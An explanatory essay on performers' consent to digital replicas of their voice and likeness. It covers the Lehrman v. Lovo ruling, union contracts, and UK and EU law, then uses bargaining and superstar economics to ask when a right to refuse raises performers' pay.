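# Bargaining power and consent to digital replicas of performers

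## Digital replicas, and who owns what in a performance

A digital replica is a realistic computer-generated copy of an identifiable person's voice or appearance, used in a performance the person did not give or in one that somebody has materially altered. Film studios use replicas to make actors look decades younger, musicians can use them to release new songs, and software companies rent out cloned voices for narration. Laws and union agreements increasingly require the performer's consent first. Performers usually give that consent to an intermediary, such as a studio, record label, game publisher or voice platform, which owns or controls the recordings and can hire somebody else.

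A producer can turn away an actor who refuses a body scan from which a replica could be built, according to *A.I. Consent* (2024), a bulletin for members of SAG-AFTRA, the main American screen performers' union. Producers had always been free to reject anyone for any lawful reason, and they had made scans a condition of work before the union's new contract, though less openly. The contract gave actors notice and a say over later uses of the replica, but no right to keep the part if they refused the scan.

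Performers at the bottom of the pay scale can have even less choice. The news site Capital & Main reported that Kreuzer, a background actor on the Star Wars series *The Mandalorian*, was scanned on a day that paid $170. Her phone was locked up, so she could not call her union for advice. She says the promised additional work never came, and she does not know what happened to her replica. Neither Disney nor its subsidiary Lucasfilm, which produced the series, answered the site's questions about scanning background actors.

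### One recording, several uses

A recording, a computer model trained on it, and an imitation of the person recorded are different things, though they are easy to confuse. In *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP*, a commentary on the New York case Lehrman v. Lovo, the law professor Tushnet (2025) describes a $400 voice job that illustrates the difference. The voice actor Sage took the job through Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelancers. Her client was Lovo, which sells subscriptions to text-to-speech software. When she asked what the recordings were for, a Lovo representative told her that they were test scripts for radio advertisements, for internal use only, and so would "not require rights of any sort".

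According to her complaint, Lovo played her original recording to investors next to a synthetic version, used it to train its software, Genny, and sold subscribers a voice called "Sally Coleman" that was a clone of hers. (A fellow plaintiff, Lehrman, had accepted $1,200 for what Lovo described as academic research. The two say they discovered the cloning when they heard his voice narrating part of a podcast.)

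If the allegations are right, "Sally Coleman" is a digital replica of Sage, even though Lovo gave it a different name. A training licence, which is permission to use recordings to build an AI model, would have let Lovo train Genny on Sage's recording, but permission to imitate her is separate. A model can learn how English sentences rise and fall from thousands of speakers without any one speaker's voice being offered for sale, and Lovo did advertise Genny as the product of "1000s of voices". If Lovo had used Genny to generate a voice that nobody could identify, the result would have been a synthetic performer, a computer-generated character that is not meant to be recognisable as any real performer.

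The boundary between digital replicas and synthetic performers is less clear than the definitions suggest. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Synthetic Performer* (2024) requires a synthetic performer to be "wholly synthetic and not based on an actual performer". Read literally, that would exclude most output of a model trained on performers' recordings. Recognisability is the more workable test, and the union also uses it. A character designed to resemble an actual performer counts as a replica. A company also needs a performer's consent if it types that person's name and, say, "nose" into an image generator and gets a recognisable nose.

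A federal court ruled on Lovo's motion to dismiss in July 2025. At that stage a court decides only whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim. The court reached several different conclusions on the claims about Sage's one recording.

| Lovo's alleged conduct | Legal basis of the claim | Ruling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Playing the original recording to investors and in marketing | Copyright | Goes ahead |
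| Training Genny on the recording | Copyright | Fails for now, because the complaint did not explain what training involves |
| Generating new speech in the cloned voice | Copyright | Fails |
| Using the cloned voice to promote and sell the software | New York's right of publicity | Goes ahead |
| Breaking its assurances about use | Contract | Goes ahead |

### The layers of rights

The copyright rulings follow from the fact that copyright attaches to the recording. Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that copyright in a recording forbids direct copying of the fixed sounds but does not forbid imitation. The case tests this rule unusually well because the actors themselves claimed the copyright. (Fiverr's special terms for voice-over work give an ordinary buyer only basic rights.) Even so, copyright did not protect them against the clones.

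The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, published in March 2026, lists the first owners of copyright under British law: the producer for a sound recording, the producer and principal director jointly for a film, and the photographer for a photograph. The person whose face or voice is recorded is not on that list. If a replica copied a substantial part of an old film, the actor would generally have to depend on the copyright owner choosing to sue.

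Britain and the EU also give performers rights separate from copyright. In the UK these come from the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988. A performer can refuse to let anyone record a live performance, and can control the copying and distribution of recordings afterwards. The rights generally last 50 years, or 70 from release for a sound recording. They mostly don't cover replicas, because they protect the recording of a performance and not its style or substance.

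If a video game publisher reuses an actor's recording of the line "Open the gate" in a sequel, it copies a recording and needs her consent, unless she has already signed away that right. If it uses a model to generate "Close the gate" in her voice, no recording of her saying that line exists. The Act also covers recordings made "indirectly" from other recordings, and a performer could try to argue that this includes a clone. The government thinks she is unlikely to succeed where the protected performance is not present in the output. In *Behind the Scenes*, a University of Glasgow study of British screen performers, Ehlinger, Thomas and colleagues also conclude that the law stops people copying the recording but leaves them free to mimic the voice or likeness.

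EU performers also have some rights against the companies they contract with, including to receive reports on what their work earns and, in some circumstances, to take back rights they have transferred. These rights help performers get better terms for a performance. They do not themselves forbid an imitation, although personality rights in several EU countries may.

Sage needed a right in her identity. In the United States that is the right of publicity, which lets people control certain commercial uses of their name, likeness or voice. Most states recognise it in some form. There is no federal version, though the NO FAKES bill in Congress would create one for replicas. New York's statute covers the use of a person's voice for advertising or trade. The court held that the statute can cover a computer-made clone, and that Lovo could not avoid it by giving the clone a made-up name.

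Tushnet is more doubtful. She reads New York's law as covering little beyond advertising, so it may not apply to the sale of the cloned voice itself, and she asks how much of the actors' loss came from the advertisements. If she is right, a company that sold clones without advertising them would face much less legal risk under that statute than Lovo did.

The UK has no equivalent. A famous performer might sue for passing off, the common-law claim against a business that misrepresents its goods as somebody else's. She would have to show a commercial reputation, a misrepresentation likely to mislead consumers, and damage. Nobody had tested such a claim against a replica in court when the government wrote its report. The government doubted that lesser-known artists have enough reputation to win, and was unsure whether a track labelled "AI-generated" misrepresents anything.

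The UK government proposed to consider a new personality right. Its consultation on replicas was due in summer 2026, but in a letter of 13 October the chair of the culture committee was still asking the minister when it would begin (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026). More than 6,000 people, including Cate Blanchett and Ian McKellen, have since signed an open letter calling for action (Bryant, *Cate Blanchett, Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and More Urge UK Government*, 2026).

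In Britain and the EU, data protection law also governs what organisations do with information about identifiable people, which includes a recognisable voice or face no matter who owns the recording. In principle this gives it a wider reach than copyright, but performers' groups told the UK government that enforcement is weak and that the regulator needs more resources. Consent is also only one of the grounds on which the law generally lets a company process personal data, so a company may be able to use a performer's data even if the performer refuses.

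A game publisher may own every line an actor ever recorded for it, but that ownership doesn't settle whether it may generate new ones. Copyright lets it reissue the old lines and stop others from copying them. It also has the clean recordings from which a good replica is easiest to make, which is a large practical advantage. Its right to imitate the actor depends on local law and the contract. In New York, her right of publicity may prevent it. Under a union contract, the publisher may own the replica itself and still need her consent to use it, as studios do under the terms in SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Principal Basics* (2024). In Britain, without such a contract, data protection law is quite possibly the only obstacle. The same gap in British law leaves a rival publisher with no recordings of its own fairly free to commission an imitation.

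### Signing rights away

Because the law is so patchy, much depends on the contract. An assignment transfers ownership of a right, and the performer has no further say over it. A licence permits stated uses (this game, in English, for five years) while the performer keeps the right. A buy-out is a single payment for all or nearly all future uses. In principle, ownership and payment can be settled separately. A singer can assign her rights and still collect royalties, and an actor can license one use for a flat fee. In practice, assignments and buy-outs are combined so often that Wolters Kluwer's *Performers’ rights in the age of generative AI*, a post on the publisher's copyright blog, defines a buy-out as the transfer of all rights in a performance.

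In *Urgent Information on Galaxy Video Game Casting* (2026), the British performers' union Equity warned members about a casting call that combined a full assignment of rights to the publisher, permission to train AI and build a voice model, and a one-off fee. Equity said the publisher could then make a sequel with an actor's AI voice without paying the actor more, and the actor would have no right to object to what the voice was made to say.

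British law does little to soften such terms. Performers can assign their economic rights with no mechanism for getting them back, as Wolters Kluwer notes. They can also waive their moral rights, which are the rights to a credit and to object to derogatory treatment of a performance, though according to Ehlinger and colleagues, screen performers mostly lack even those. The UK government has anecdotal evidence that performers often hand their rights in recordings to the producer or director. They could hand over a new right against replicas too, and the two sides in the government's consultation evidently knew this. Some performers asked for a right they could not assign, while organisations that represent performers commercially often wanted an assignable one.

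Contracts can also narrow consent. Cedar News' *Actors in UK to get more rights over their ‘digital replicas’* (2026) reports that a deal between Equity and British producers would limit permission to a specific project, replacing "blanket consent". But a contract binds only the parties to it. Sage could hold Lovo to its assurances because Lovo had given them to her, but she would have no contract to enforce against a stranger who cloned her voice from a published advertisement.

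### What consent is for

People who call for consent want it to do several jobs, and a rule that does one of them may fail at the others.

Dignity is the most personal interest at stake. One of Lovo's founders boasted that customers could make a cloned voice "say anything that you want", and a performer may object to that however much it pays. The concern is greatest for children. *UK Agents and Actors Rally Against AI Clauses in Contracts* (Knapp, 2026) describes an open letter from British agents, with more than 900 signatures, about a major studio that refuses to remove an AI clause from its contracts for child voice actors. The agents wrote that a child's voice should not become "a permanent commercial asset" before the child is able to decide.

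Income is a different concern. A performer might be happy for a replica to work in her place as long as she gets a decent share of what it earns. Consent would matter to her mainly because it lets her set a price.

Future work is the hardest of the three to protect by individual consent. Lovo sold its voices as a way to save money on voice-overs, the work that people like Sage are paid to do. One actor told Ehlinger and colleagues that when he was unavailable for a commercial one day, AI did the voice-over instead. His account doesn't suggest that the voice was a copy of his. If it was synthetic, or another actor's licensed replica, his right to refuse a copy of his own voice would not have protected the job. A performer can even be paid well for her replica and then lose later jobs to it.

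The risk of objecting to a replica also depends on who is making it. In April 2023 someone released "Heart on My Sleeve", a song with imitation vocals of Drake and The Weeknd that drew more than 9 million views and streams before it came down. Neither singer risked a job by objecting. But an actor who refuses a studio's scan may lose the part, and the studio may find someone else to sign the same form for the same money. Her refusal keeps her likeness out of the studio's computers, which is worth something, but it earns her nothing and does not stop the studio from using replicas of others. Even with the clearest legal right to refuse, Kreuzer would have had to weigh refusing against $170 and the hope of more work. When does a right to refuse change what a performer gets?

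## What bargaining theory predicts about a right to refuse

Economists usually start with each side's outside option, which is what that side would get if the talks failed. A performer's outside option is what she would earn from other work if she turned down the film, and the producer's might be what he would get by hiring another actor or making no film. The surplus is whatever the two can make together beyond their outside options, and a side's bargaining share is the fraction of the surplus it captures.

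### Nash's bargaining problem

The standard model comes from Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), which cites negotiation between an employer and a union as one example. Nash considers every outcome that two people could agree on and measures how much each would gain compared with no agreement. He then asks where they would settle if both were rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences.

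Nash imposes three conditions. The two parties never settle for an outcome if another is better for both. Removing outcomes they would not have chosen does not change their choice. If their positions are interchangeable, they gain equally. Only the outcome that maximizes the product of their gains satisfies all three conditions. When the parties can pay each other in money, they therefore split the surplus equally.

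Suppose a film is worth 2,000 to a producer before it pays the performer, who could earn 600 elsewhere. Assume for now that the producer has nobody else to cast and would have no film without her. The surplus from an agreement is then 1,400. If her pay is w, she gains w − 600 and the producer gains 2,000 − w. The product of these gains is largest when w is 1,300, so each side gains 700.

Most working actors don't bargain with studios as equals, so later economists let the two gains carry different weights. If the performer's bargaining share is 20%, the parties maximise

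(w − 600)^0.2 × (2,000 − w)^0.8

and her pay is 600 + 0.2 × 1,400 = 880. The 20% is an assumption for the sake of the example, and nobody has measured it.

There are reasons to expect a low figure, though. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) derives Nash's result from models in which the two sides take turns making offers. They settle either because they are impatient or because talks might collapse. The more impatient side generally does worse, and an actor between jobs is usually in more of a hurry than a studio.

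### Adding a replica

Now suppose the producer can also make a digital replica of the performer. The replica adds 1,000 to what the producer earns, perhaps because it can appear in a sequel, and costs the performer 300 in lost work.

If she doesn't know about the replica, she negotiates over the film alone and gets 880. She then loses 300 in other work and ends up with 580, less than the 600 she would have earned by refusing the job.

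If she does know, she needs 900 to be no worse off: 600 for the work she gives up now and 300 for the work she loses later. The film and the replica are worth 3,000 together, so the surplus is 2,100. Her fifth of that is 420, which brings her pay to 1,320, made up of 880 for the film and 440 for the replica.

This calculation gives the same result whether or not the law gives her a veto over the replica. If she has a veto, the producer buys her consent as part of hiring her. If she has none, she knows the producer will copy her if she takes the job, so she asks for more money. She gets 1,320 either way, because she has to sell the veto to get the part.

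But knowing about the replica is worth 440 to her and costs the producer 440, so the producer has a good reason to keep the clause vague.

### Coase on who holds a right

The veto makes no difference here for a reason that *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) illustrates with a farmer and a cattle-raiser. The cattle stray onto the farmer's land, and a third steer would destroy another $3 of crops. If the cattle-raiser is liable for the damage, the third steer costs him $3 in compensation. If he isn't liable, the farmer would pay him up to $3 to do without it, so keeping the steer means giving up $3. As long as bargaining costs nothing, the cattle-raiser therefore keeps the same number of cattle under either rule, though the rule can change who pays whom.

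Performers care a great deal about who pays whom. Suppose a software company that has no job to offer a performer builds a replica from her published recordings. The company makes 1,000, and she loses 300 in work. Without a veto, she is 300 worse off, and she can't profitably pay the company to stop because it gains more from the replica than she loses. With a veto, she can charge 440, which covers the lost work and leaves her 140 ahead. The replica is made either way, but the veto leaves her 440 better off than she would be without it.

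A performer's consent right can be worth a lot against a stranger and nothing against an employer. In Coase's terms, she holds the right in both cases, but the producer decides whether she gets the job.

Even the claim that the same replicas will exist under either rule depends on strict assumptions. In Medema's (2020) careful restatement of Coase's result, people must be rational and bargaining must be costless. For the rule to have no effect on what gets made, people must also be able to back their preferences with money. (There is a further technical condition, roughly that a person's wealth doesn't change how they value the things at stake.)

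Suppose the replica would earn the software company 1,000 but cost the performer 1,300 in future work. Under Coase's assumptions, nobody would make it, because she would lose more than the company would gain. If she has a veto, she can refuse. Without one, she would have to pay the company more than 1,000 not to make it, and if she has only 600 in savings, the company goes ahead.

Coase called costless bargaining a "very unrealistic assumption". People have to find each other, negotiate, write a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. Checking is especially hard with replicas. A background actor like Kreuzer, who doesn't know what became of her scan, can hardly enforce a limit on its use.

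### Asking for consent later

Suppose the producer must ask for consent when it wants to use the replica. By then the film is out and audiences know the character by the performer's face, so the producer can't replace her with someone else. Suppose her bargaining share therefore rises to 50%. The surplus is 700, which is the replica's value of 1,000 less the 300 she loses in work. Her fee is the 300 in lost work plus half the surplus, or 300 + 350 = 650.

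If the producer didn't foresee this, it has already paid her 880 for the film, so she gets a total of 1,530. Actors whose films came out before anyone thought of replicas are in roughly this position, unless they signed the rights away. Studios didn't cut these actors' fees to offset a payment they didn't expect to make. A new consent right that covers old performances could therefore be worth more to them than to an actor starting out.

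A producer that anticipates the performer's stronger position in the later deal offers her less at the start. Her fifth of the whole 2,100 surplus is still 420. She can expect 350 of that from the later deal, so only 70 has to come from the hiring fee, which falls to 670. Her total is 670 + 650, which is 1,320 again.

A minimum scale, the lowest pay that a union agreement allows, can block that cut. If the minimum is 880, the producer pays 880 for the film and 650 for the replica, a total of 1,530. It still makes 1,470, so it has reason to hire her.

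The minimum works only if the producer can't buy consent when hiring the performer. Otherwise the producer offers 1,320 for the whole package, which is well above the minimum, and the performer is no better off than she was without the minimum.

Combining the two rules can also eliminate jobs. A smaller film might be worth 500 without the replica and 1,500 with it. The producer won't make it at a total cost of 1,530, although a bundled deal would have paid the performer 1,020.

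### Rivals for the same part

So far the producer has had nobody else to cast, but most performers have competitors. Suppose a second actor, equally good and with the same alternatives, would do the film and accept the replica for 1,320. The producer and the first performer then have only 420 to divide, the difference between 1,320 and the 900 she needs. She gets a fifth of it, so her pay is 984. But the producer can use that price to bargain the second actor down to about 917, and repeating the process moves the price towards 900. At 900, neither actor is better off than if the film did not exist.

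A performer who refuses the replica does worse still. The producer makes 2,100 by hiring a rival who consents for a fee of 900, but only 2,000 by hiring the performer who refuses, even if she works for free. So she can't keep her veto and win the part back by accepting a lower fee.

Asking for consent later also doesn't help much when an actor has rivals. Actors who expect to net 350 from the replica will compete for the part until the hiring fee falls to 250, and the total is again 900. A minimum scale of 880 with separate consent raises the total to 1,530. The minimum is therefore worth 630 to an easily replaced actor, far more than the 210 it is worth to one with no rivals.

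Joint refusal removes the producer's alternative directly. If every suitable actor refuses the replica for less than 1,320, the producer must again choose between paying that price and making no film, so pay returns to 1,320. But each actor can gain by undercutting the others. Suppose ten actors are competing for the part and all refuse to accept less. Each has a one-in-ten chance of clearing 1,020 after lost work and will otherwise earn 600, for an average of 642. An actor who quietly offers to accept the replica for 1,000 gets the part and clears 700. Joint refusal therefore needs something to stop actors from undercutting each other, such as a union rule or the expectation that actors who refuse now will benefit when others do the same later.

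| Situation | Hiring fee | Later replica fee | Left after lost work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turns the film down | None | None | 600 |
| Doesn't know about the replica | 880 | None | 580 |
| Knows, and consents when hired | 1,320 | None | 1,020 |
| Consents later, and the producer expects it | 670 | 650 | 1,020 |
| Consents later, with a minimum scale of 880 | 880 | 650 | 1,230 |
| Consents when hired, with rivals for the part | Towards 900 | None | Towards 600 |
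| Same, but the rivals refuse jointly | 1,320 | None | 1,020 |

These figures depend on how outside options enter the model. *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) argues that an outside option should affect the deal only if the person would really leave to take it, and the experiment favoured this view. A fifth of 2,000 is 400, less than the 600 the performer could get elsewhere, so the producer would only have to match the 600. On this approach, the film alone pays 600 and the film with the replica pays 900. But a veto that she sells when hired still adds nothing, and later consent with a minimum of 880 still brings in 1,530.

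### When consent helps

In this model, five things make consent worth more to a performer: she knows about the replica (disclosure), she gives consent separately from taking the job, she is hard to replace when the producer asks, a pay floor stops the producer from recovering the consent payment by lowering her hiring fee, and her rivals also refuse.

A performer doesn't need all five conditions. Disclosure comes first, because she can't charge for a use she doesn't know about. Separation, scarcity and a pay floor then work only as a set, because if one is missing, most or all of the gain from the other two can disappear. Alternatively, collective refusal can raise pay even when consent is bundled with the job.

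Scarcity is the condition that technology is most likely to erode. Suppose that when the producer comes back for consent, it could use a synthetic performer instead and still earn 600 of the extra 1,000. The replica is then worth only 400 more than the alternative. Subtracting her 300 in lost work leaves a surplus of 100 to split, so her fee drops from 650 to 350. If the synthetic performer is worth 700 or more, no fee would make both sides better off. A star whose own face sells tickets is probably less exposed to this.

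The best evidence on how people respond to disclosure comes from noncompete clauses, which stop workers from joining a competitor for some time after they leave. Workers who sign noncompetes, like performers who consent to replicas, give up a right in the paperwork for a job, usually before they know what they will lose.

Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr (2026), in *Clause and Effect*, sent about 14,000 real job offers to freelance recruiters. They randomly assigned each offer to have no noncompete clause, a noncompete on page seven of the contract, or a noncompete that was announced in the first message and required a separate signature on page one. The clause on page seven had no clear effect on how many people completed the job. Half of those who opened that version of the contract spent 2.6 seconds or less on the page, although recruiters should be more likely than most people to notice such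 clauses because they work in hiring.

Announcing the noncompete clause cut the number of people who signed and did the work by 15%, about the same effect as lowering pay by $12 an hour. But only about 1% of everyone invited tried to negotiate their pay, and prominent clauses didn't increase that number overall. Those who signed a noncompete earned no more per hour than those who had none, though the experimenters set wages at random, and a firm free to choose its own wages might have raised them. This suggests that requiring a separate signature for a replica will make a performer notice the clause, and perhaps walk away, but won't necessarily get her a better price.

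Timing is a problem outside experiments too. *Noncompete Agreements in the US Labor Force* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2021) found that about a third of employees with noncompetes first saw the clause after they had accepted the job. Only 10% of all employees with noncompetes negotiated over the clause. Employees who had early notice had better outcomes, but employers who give early notice may also be better in other ways.

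### Limits on what performers may sign away

If performers keep giving up their veto for nothing, one remedy is to make it inalienable, so that no contract can transfer or waive it. The law professor Jennifer Rothman makes a legal case for limits of this kind. The economic case faces the objection that the law shouldn't stop two adults from making a deal that harms nobody else.

Basu (2007), in *Coercion, contract and the limits of the market*, accepts freedom of contract as a good default rule and rejects the most popular reason for overriding it, that one party is much more powerful than the other. If courts threw out contracts between rich and poor on that ground, the rich would stop making them, and the poor could no longer get loans and other things they need. Similarly, a studio that expected courts to cancel any unknown actor's consent might stop hiring unknown actors.

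Basu argues that one worker who signs away a right may have no noticeable effect on anyone else, but when thousands sign, employers can offer worse terms on jobs that let workers keep the right. The people who most want to keep it then lose out. He compares this to adding sugar to coffee, where a few hundred grains change the taste even though nobody would notice one more. Each worker may sensibly choose to sign, even though all of them may prefer that nobody could. His historical example is the "yellow-dog" contract, banned by Congress in 1932, in which American workers promised not to join a union.

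The 600 in the film example shows how this could happen to performers. It consists of other jobs. If each of those jobs also comes to require a replica that costs her 300, and pays no more than before, then her outside option is really 300. Competition for the film now pushes pay towards 600 instead of 900. No single actor's signature did this to her. (Training data may raise a similar problem, when other people's recordings help a company to build a voice that competes with hers.)

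Basu says he has proved only that this is logically possible, and that someone would have to show it happening in a realistic market. The purpose of the limit also matters. Towse (2018), in *Copyright Reversion in The Creative Industries*, observes that European Commission documents sometimes justify fair pay for creators on grounds of efficiency and sometimes purely on grounds of equity. In the film example the case is mostly about equity, because the replica creates more value than it destroys and the dispute is over who gets that value. That favours a ban on bundling consent into the job over a ban on replicas.

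The main objection to inalienable rights is that performers will pay for them in advance. *More Rights, Less Income?* (Karas and Kirstein, 2017) makes this argument about a German copyright reform passed at the end of 2016. Legislators worried that authors were accepting too little money for buy-outs, so they gave authors a right to license a work to a second publisher after ten years, which no contract can remove.

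In Karas and Kirstein's model, an author first bargains with one publisher, which then decides how much to spend on promoting the work. If the work succeeds, a second publisher may buy a licence and compete with the first. Knowing this from the beginning, the first publisher pays the author less upfront, both because she can expect a second payment and because competition would reduce its profits. It also spends less on promotion, which makes success less likely.

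The reform can raise or lower the author's lifetime income. She always gains if the two publishers would barely compete, but almost always loses if they would compete fiercely, even if she is a star who can demand most of the second publisher's profit. In the version of the paper Karas and Kirstein published in 2019, authors gain when a new publisher takes up a work the first one has abandoned.

The upfront payment falls for the same reason that the hiring fee fell from 880 to 670. But a second publisher sells the same book and takes customers from the first, while a performer who withholds consent to a replica doesn't affect the original film's earnings. In the film example, the total stays at 1,320.

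The effect on investment applies better to replicas. Suppose the producer must spend 400 on a scan before it can ask for consent to use the replica. The project would still produce a joint gain of 300, because the replica is worth 1,000 to the producer and costs the performer 300 in lost work. But once the scan exists, the performer will charge 650, and the producer will lose 50 overall. Unless the producer can settle the price in advance, it won't make the scan, and both sides will miss out on a share of the gain.

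Karas and Kirstein offer a model but no data on actual contracts. The evidence on noncompetes is more favorable to legal limits. Johnson, Lavetti and Lipsitz (2025) found in *The Labor Market Effects of Legal Restrictions on Worker Mobility* that workers in the United States earn less and change jobs less when the law makes noncompetes easier to enforce. If workers were fairly paid for giving up their freedom to move, stronger enforcement should not leave them poorer. Enforcement harms workers by weakening their outside options, and the harm spreads to workers across state borders, which is close to the kind of effect Basu had in mind. When Hawaii banned noncompetes for technology workers, pay for new hires rose by 4%, according to *A Review of the Economic Evidence on Noncompete Agreements*. In Cowgill and colleagues' experiment, removing the clause raised workers' combined earnings from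 the two competing firms by 12% to 17%.

The comparison with noncompetes is imperfect, because a noncompete bars a worker from her next job, while a replica only makes her less likely to get one. Still, it suggests that protecting workers from signing away a right need not lower their pay by as much as the right is worth.

Germany also regulates pay directly. Since July 2002, an author whose agreed pay is not equitable has been able to demand a change to the contract. According to the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2013), Germany's constitutional court, the legislature introduced this rule because authors tend to have a weaker bargaining position than the companies that exploit their works. In the model, the rule is a pay floor set after the contract is agreed, so it doesn't help a performer who doesn't want a replica at any price.

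### Risk, debt, reputation and blacklisting

The example assumes that everybody knows the replica will be made, but usually nobody knows. Suppose there is an even chance that the producer will want it. If the performer consents when hired, she gets 1,100 either way. If she consents later, she gets 775 when hired and another 650 only if the producer asks for the replica, which also averages 1,100.

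One advantage of later consent here is that she gets the extra money when the replica takes work from her. But she also gets 325 less at the start, and she never sees that money if the producer doesn't call.

An actor with debts may not be able to wait. Karas and Kirstein describe a young author who depends on immediate income, fears that her career will fade, and may reasonably prefer to sell her rights permanently. A rule that forbids such a sale protects her future interests at the expense of her present needs. Debt also weakens an actor's position in the first negotiation, because an outside option that starts paying in three months does not cover rent due this week.

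Reputation can work for or against an actor. Good actors may avoid a producer that misuses replicas, or charge it more, if they hear about the misuse. But an actor who insists on her rights may become known as difficult. German legislators feared that publishers would jointly refuse to work with authors who sued over their pay.

Such a threat can lower the performer's pay even if nobody carries it out. In the later negotiation, where she is irreplaceable, she charges 650. Suppose she believes that refusing would cost her 200 in future jobs with this producer and producers allied with it. A deal is then worth 200 more to her because it avoids that loss, and splitting the gain equally lowers her fee by 100, to 550. If she believes refusing would cost her 700, the fee falls to 300, which just covers the work she loses to the replica.

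## How replicas change earnings in markets with stars

Entertainment already pays a few people far more than the rest. Economists call this a superstar effect when it happens because technology lets each performer serve a larger market. Digital replicas are such a technology, and a great many performers can lose work to a single replica of somebody famous.

### Why a few performers earn so much

The economist Sherwin Rosen gave the standard explanation for stars' high earnings in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981). Before recording, a singer could fill only one hall a night, so singers of all levels found audiences. Now that recordings cost almost nothing to copy, everybody can listen to the best singer, even if she is only slightly better than the next one.

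Koenig (2021) models superstar earnings formally in *Technical Change and Superstar Effects*. Each theatre hires one actor, and talent is worth more on a bigger stage, so the best actor ends up in the biggest theatre. Pay is then proportional to talent raised to some power, and the power grows as large audiences become cheaper to serve. If the power is 2, an actor who is 10% more talented than her rival earns 21% more than he does. If new technology raises the power to 8, she earns 114% more, even though neither actor's talent has changed.

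Rosen's theory explains stars' high earnings only if talent is unequal. Adler (2005) points out in *Stardom and Talent* that if several singers are equally good, one of them still captures the whole market under Rosen's theory, because a recording costs the same to make however many copies it sells. But any of the others could replace her, so she has to sell at cost and stays poor.

Adler has argued since 1985 that many artists are good enough to be stars and that shared familiarity determines which few of them become stars. People enjoy an artist more as they learn about her, and it is easier to learn about someone whom friends discuss and newspapers cover. A small early lead, perhaps from pure luck, can therefore keep growing. The Queen Elizabeth piano competition, which assigns the order of performance at random, provides some evidence. Ginsburgh and van Ours found that the order affects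 the results, and that pianists who do well have more success afterwards.

A replica's value depends on which of these theories is closer to the truth. A cloned voice reading a new script sounds like the star, but the software or another actor may have to supply the timing. The replica may therefore lose much of what made the star valuable if audiences pay for talent, but it keeps most of that value if they pay for familiarity. In that case, even a star who retired decades ago is worth copying.

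### Television as a test

Koenig uses the arrival of television in the United States to test the superstar theory, with census data from 1940 to 1970. Successful entertainers had typically played to a few hundred people at a time. Early television stations had to film live and near their antennas, so a new station gave local entertainers a far bigger audience. Koenig compares how the earnings of actors, athletes, dancers, musicians and other entertainers changed across 722 local labour markets as stations opened in some but not others.

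The government had ranked places in advance by fixed characteristics such as population, which eases the worry that stations opened where show business was already booming. In 1948 the regulator discovered an error in its model of how signals travel and stopped issuing licences for four years. Top incomes did not jump for entertainers in places that narrowly missed out on a station, or for doctors, engineers and managers in places that got one. After videotape arrived in 1956, stations no longer needed to film locally, and by 1970 the local effect on entertainers' top incomes had gone.

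A station roughly doubled the share of local entertainers in the top 1% of American earners while it lasted, from 4% to 8%. The share between the 95th and 99th percentiles rose by about half, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. Fewer entertainers had incomes between the 25th and 90th percentiles, and more had low incomes. Employment of entertainers fell by about 13% in areas that could receive a signal, though the true fall could be anywhere from about 1% to more than 20%.

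One of the winners was Korla Pandit, an organist who pretended to be Indian and became popular on local television in Los Angeles. He never became famous nationally, and by the 1960s he was reportedly teaching piano and playing at shopping-mall openings.

About 60% of the television stars Koenig traced were already in the top tenth of earners in 1940. Koenig takes this as a sign that television rewarded the same talents as before. The finding fits Adler's theory just as well, since these people were presumably also the best known.

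Superstar effects don't arise in every kind of work. Koenig told the American Economic Association that listening to two mediocre comedians is "just not nearly as rewarding" as one good show. Crowd scenes are probably different, because a producer who needs fifty passers-by gains little from hiring one exceptional performer. Replicas can still replace background actors, but the savings would go mainly to producers.

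### What a replica adds

Television let a star reach a much larger audience with each performance, but she still had to give every performance herself. Even if a million screens showed her advertisement, she might have time to record only one in an afternoon. A replica removes that limit. It can be used to make a different advertisement for each of five hundred car dealers, work that used to go to less famous actors.

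Suppose there are 40 such jobs. Buyers value the star at 12 per job and any other performer at 10. The others will work for 4, and there are enough of them that competition keeps their pay at 4. A buyer who hires one of them gains 6, so the star can charge at most 6, which also leaves the buyer with a gain of 6. Assume that buyers choose the star when the gains are equal. She has time for 10 jobs and earns 60. The others do the remaining 30 jobs and share 120.

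If only the star has a replica, and it costs nothing to run, she takes all 40 jobs at a price of 6 and earns 240, while the others earn nothing. Buyers are as well off as before, so the star gets the entire benefit of the technology. Of her extra 180, 120 used to go to the other performers, and 60 comes from 30 buyers who now pay more for a performer they like slightly better.

The others may find different work that pays 4, in which case they lose no income overall. But Adler notes that artists also get satisfaction from practising their art, which he calls psychic income. When they lose that, nobody else gains it.

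If every performer can have a replica at no cost, the performers other than the star undercut each other until their price falls from 4 to zero. A buyer can then gain 10 without hiring the star, so she can charge only 2. She still gets all 40 jobs but earns only 80 in total.

| Who has a replica | Star's price | Star earns | Others earn | Buyers gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 6 | 60 | 120 | 240 |
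| Only the star | 6 | 240 | 0 | 240 |
| Everyone, with consent | 2 | 80 | 0 | 400 |
| Everyone, and no one needs consent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 480 |

Adler describes a similar example by Lex Borghans and Loek Groot (1998), in which free copying of every artist leaves the star no richer. Borghans and Groot concluded that audiences must stay loyal to whoever is known to be "the best", even when a rival is cheap enough to make up for being worse. Adler replies that this loyalty makes more sense if audiences value popularity. On his theory, the star in the example might also become more valuable by doing all 40 jobs, because more people would know her. If her value rose to 14, she could charge 4 per job and earn 160, even with everyone else replicated.

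### Who gains from a right to refuse

In the last row of the table, any company can copy the star without asking, so competition drives the price of her voice down to zero. A consent right is therefore worth 240 to her if she is the only performer with a replica, and 80 if everyone has one. The right has no monetary value for the other performers, because the star's replica takes the jobs whether or not they refuse consent.

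The other performers can make the star richer by refusing to license replicas. If they all refuse, buyers have to pay 4 for an alternative, and the star's price rises from 2 back to 6. A minimum fee of 4 for every replica job would have the same effect. It would protect the star from cheap competition and leave everyone else with nothing, whereas the pay floor in the film example helped the easily replaced actor most.

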